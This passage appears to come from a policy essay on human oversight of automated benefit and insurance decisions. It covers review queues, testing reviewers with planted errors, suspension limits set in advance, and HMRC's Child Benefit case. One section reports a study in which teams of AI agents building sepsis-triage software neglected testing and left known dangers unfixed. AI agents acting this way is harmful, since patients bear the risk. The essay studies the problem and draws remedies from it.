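Here *u* is the share of review time in use, and *v* measures how much cases vary in length (the variance of the lengths divided by the square of their mean). Suppose one specialist handles all disputes about disability equipment, which take four hours on average, and *v* is 1.

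| Share of the specialist's time in use | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 working hours |
| 75% | 12 hours |
| 90% | 36 hours |
| 95% | 76 hours |
| 99% | 396 hours, about a quarter of a working year |

If cases arrive independently, as the formula assumes, a large team sharing one queue would have waits of minutes, even at 95% of capacity. The main danger for such a team is a burst of complaints with a common cause. If a faulty update produces 10,000 extra complaints, a team with 15,000 spare reviews a year clears them in eight months. If the same team normally receives 57,000 complaints a year, it has only 3,000 spare reviews and needs more than three years. Reviewers can use quiet periods to read flagged claims, which can wait, and return to complaints when the queue grows.

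A backlog can also reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a long queue sensibly checks fewer of the AI's outputs and spends less time on each.

Real programmes fall behind in this way. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments and are supposed to respond within 72 hours. Government records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, show widespread delays in the pilot's first few months.

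### How the split changes with the stakes

The agency should spend more review time on decisions that do more harm when they are wrong. If 9,500 denials a year, instead of 2,000, would end someone's nursing care, spending an hour on each would take as much time as 38,000 of the agency's 128,000 reviews. The agency could stop reading the risk model's flags, which have the lowest direct value apart from random audits, and audit each group twice a year instead of four times. That would free the extra 30,000 reviews it needs without making complaints wait longer.

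At the other extreme, suppose the system decides refunds of $20. If a review costs the agency $15 in staff time, reading a complaint with a 50% chance of success is worth only $8. It would be cheaper to pay small disputed refunds automatically and check a sample for abuse, while keeping the random audits. The 16,000 reviews for the overall audit and for rereading old cases would occupy two or three people.

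### Testing the reviewers

All these values depend on the catch rate. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, like the people who tested Claude Code's permission prompts, reading a complaint would be worth $68 instead of $400. The agency should therefore plant known errors in its reviewers' work all year round to measure this rate.

Planting 100 wrong decisions a year for each reviewer would use 2,000 reviews, or 1.6% of capacity, taken proportionally from every kind of work. If reviewers caught 80% of them, the agency would know the team's catch rate to within about two percentage points and each person's to within about eight. It could then use the team's rate to correct its audit results. If reviewers mark 4% of audited decisions as wrong and catch 80% of errors, the true error rate is probably about 5%, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and reviewers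 rarely mark a correct decision as wrong.

The planted cases should be altered copies of closed files, so that no claimant receives a deliberately wrong decision. Recording results by type of error also helps. If reviewers catch nearly every arithmetic mistake but few misreadings of the rules, they need training in the rules.

### From one upheld complaint to every similar decision

Whenever a reviewer upholds a complaint, the agency should search its logs for similar cases and reopen them itself. The same kind of search, prompted by one landlord's letter, found 30,000 probable errors.

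A regulator can extend such a search to other organisations, whose faults would not show up in the first organisation's own complaints. In August 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees American public health insurance, learned that some states' automatic renewal systems were removing people from Medicaid even when the state had information showing that they still qualified. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) reports that the agency required every state to check for the fault, and 30 said they had it. Those states had to pause the affected removals unless they could ensure that nobody eligible lost coverage, and nearly 500,000 people were due to regain coverage.

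### Limits set in advance

An agency that depends on a system will find reasons to keep it running. Agreeing on the error rate that would trigger a suspension is easier before anyone knows the next audit's results.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes such a rule for banks. A system may approve or block payments by itself only while recent random audits show that its error rate is below a set limit, and other payments go to people. Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. In simplified form, the rule is:

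*highest plausible error rate in the audit + allowance per month × age of the audit in months ≤ limit*

Suppose the benefits agency's quarterly audit finds that 5% of decisions are wrong, with a highest plausible rate of 5.7%. If the agency allows for a rise of 0.2 percentage points a month and sets its limit at 6.5%, the error rate could reach that limit four months after the audit. An agency that audited only twice a year would therefore have to suspend the system for two months in every six. A new software version needs its own test, however recent the last audit was.

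This rule requires the agency to show that the system is safe enough to continue. If the system were suspended only after an audit proved its error rate too high, it could keep running when there was little evidence, and the agency would have an incentive to audit less. But in Deng's simulations with public data on financial crime, too many audits eventually added more work than they saved, while too few delayed automation.

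The benefits agency can't realistically hand all decisions back to people, because it would need about 470 reviewers for the denials alone. It can suspend a narrower set of decisions, such as denials for missing evidence, and let the system continue to grant claims. It would also need a plan, such as provisional payments, for the people left waiting.

Penalties can be gradual too. Medicare pays contractors called recovery auditors to look for overpayments to hospitals and doctors. CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017) requires them to maintain at least 95% accuracy and keep the overturn rate at the first level of appeal below 10%. If too many of a contractor's decisions are overturned on appeal, CMS can reduce the number of records the contractor may request or stop some of its reviews. LaPointe reported for RevCycleIntelligence that contractors below 95% accuracy also lost permitted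 volume in steps. A sudden rise in the overturn rate is a good reason to slow down and investigate.

### Slowing the system when review falls behind

Hiring more reviewers may only postpone a backlog. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates that if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by only 2.6 years. For fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent applications, Naito proposes capping what enters review. The benefits agency can cap denials, since it controls how many its system issues. Capping complaints would punish claimants for the system's mistakes.

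An organisation can respond more flexibly by changing which cases go to people. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that an organisation should send fewer borderline cases to reviewers as the backlog grows, and more when the AI becomes less reliable. Drift can increase the backlog and make the AI less reliable at the same time. Beyond a certain volume of work, no rule for choosing cases keeps both errors and waits under control, so the organisation has to add reviewers or slow the system.

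For decisions that are hard to undo, *SARC* (2026) suggests comparing the wait for a reviewer with how long the action can still be reversed. If the wait is longer and the organisation cannot shorten it, the system should not act. For example, it would let nursing care continue until a person ends it.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had no such limits in 2025 when it used airline travel data to look for people who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit. It suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. HMRC says its staff made these decisions, not an automated system, but the staff were acting on matches that a computer had produced in bulk. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how a pilot had first removed people whose payroll records showed a job in the UK. When experienced staff were not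 available for the full launch, HMRC moved this check to the end of the process. It suspended payments to 23,794 people, and 59% of them turned out to be eligible.

The travel data were particularly misleading for Northern Ireland, where people could fly out of the UK and return by land from Dublin. The pilot had covered 200,000 claimants, but a senior HMRC official told Parliament that it had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Sampling Northern Ireland separately might have revealed the problem before the launch.

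In the week of 15 September, HMRC handled 4 calls from claimants for every 100 open enquiries. Two weeks later, it handled 13 per 100. It opened more than 14,000 further enquiries before it stopped at the end of October. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases, so a limit on calls *per enquiry* would have been useful, although the right limit is easy to choose afterwards. The total number of formal complaints about Child Benefit had not risen.

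HMRC's recovery was better designed. Staff ran a simpler payroll check on every open case, including those of people who had not complained, and automatically restored 5,327 payments. When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. It opened only 50 cases a week at first and checked the quality of every one, then raised the limit to 100.

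### Naming someone responsible

The National Audit Office found that HMRC had never made one senior official responsible for the project or defined how much risk it would accept. At a workshop, staff had agreed to move the payroll check without formally assessing what might go wrong.

Teams of AI agents can have a similar problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write software that would decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

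With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents wrote the software than when one agent did. With the older Claude Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on patient data or to fix a danger they had noticed outside their own task. Across the models, these differences in behaviour statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

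Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and diffuse responsibility explained less of the gap in a second task, which involved recommending news articles. Their results apply most directly to an organisation whose AI system is a team of agents. HMRC's experience is better evidence about the people who oversee such a system. Gaube and colleagues likewise argue that an organisation must explicitly assign oversight to particular people. In the benefits agency, one named official should have the power to suspend denials, and should have to explain in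 writing any decision to let them continue after the error rate passes the limit.

### Who should hold these powers

An internal team can act fastest because it has the logs and can stop the system the same day. But its members work for the organisation they are judging, and the Board of Veterans' Appeals showed how lenient such reviewers can be. An outside body should therefore draw the audit samples, choose the planted errors and recheck some of the results.

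In the United States, an agency's inspector general could do this. Inspectors general can examine an agency's files without depending on its managers' figures, but they are often too slow to decide when a system should stop. The inspector general responsible for Medicare did not report on denials from June 2019 until 2022.

A central review office could compare systems across government, as CMS did across the states. In 2016, Elaine Kamarck proposed a similar office for Congress in Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office*. Its staff would be experts in how programmes work in practice. They would gather warnings from the other oversight bodies each year, in time for budget decisions, and look for failures before these became scandals. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* endorses the idea but doubts that Congress would create the office or pay for enough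 staff.

The cost would be substantial but not unreasonable. US agencies reported 445 "high-impact" uses of AI in their 2025 inventory (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). If a central office audited 3,800 decisions from each use once a year, at 15 minutes a decision, it would need about 264 reviewers. They could detect large changes from year to year, but agencies would still have to handle complaints and watch for sudden faults themselves.

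The office's independence would depend on which branch of government it belonged to. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The president could therefore fire the head of a review office inside the executive branch after an embarrassing report. An office that worked for Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, would be better protected from the president, but it would only advise agencies, so someone else would need the power to suspend a system.

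Courts could also encourage audits by deferring to agencies that have properly audited their AI systems, as Caputo proposes. This would give agencies a strong reason to audit, but also to choose a lenient auditor, so judges would need to ask who drew the sample and what counted as an error.

### Whether oversight cancels the savings

Critics of human oversight object that it can take as much time as the automation saves. According to Bartolucci and Vivo, AI reduces the load on staff only if reviewing its work and repairing the errors reviewers miss together take less time than people would need to do the work themselves.

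The benefits agency would fail this test if people properly approved every decision, because each review would take 15 minutes, as long as a reviewer needs to judge the claim independently. Checking 1.28% of claims takes 11.5 seconds per claim, averaged over all claims. Suppose that 5% of claims go wrong, and that every error comes back to the agency and takes two hours to repair. Repairs then add six minutes per claim, and the agency still saves more than half the work. It would stop saving time only if the error rate passed about 12%, and the lost savings would then be due mainly to repairs rather than oversight.

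Cutting oversight can also create work. After HMRC moved its payroll check, it had to handle more than 22,500 calls from claimants. It still estimates that the first launch saved £60 million. This was less than half of what it had initially assumed for the year, mainly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned.

Counting only staff time also leaves out the harm to people from the many errors that never come back to the agency. At $60 an hour, deciding all 10 million claims by hand would cost $150 million, and the 20 reviewers cost about $2 million, so automation saves about $148 million before software costs. If each error does $1,000 of harm, 148,000 additional errors would cancel that saving. The system is therefore worth having only if its error rate is no more than about 1.5 percentage points above the caseworkers' rate. The agency could check this by auditing 3,800 decisions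 made by the system and 3,800 made by caseworkers on similar claims, which would cost about $114,000.
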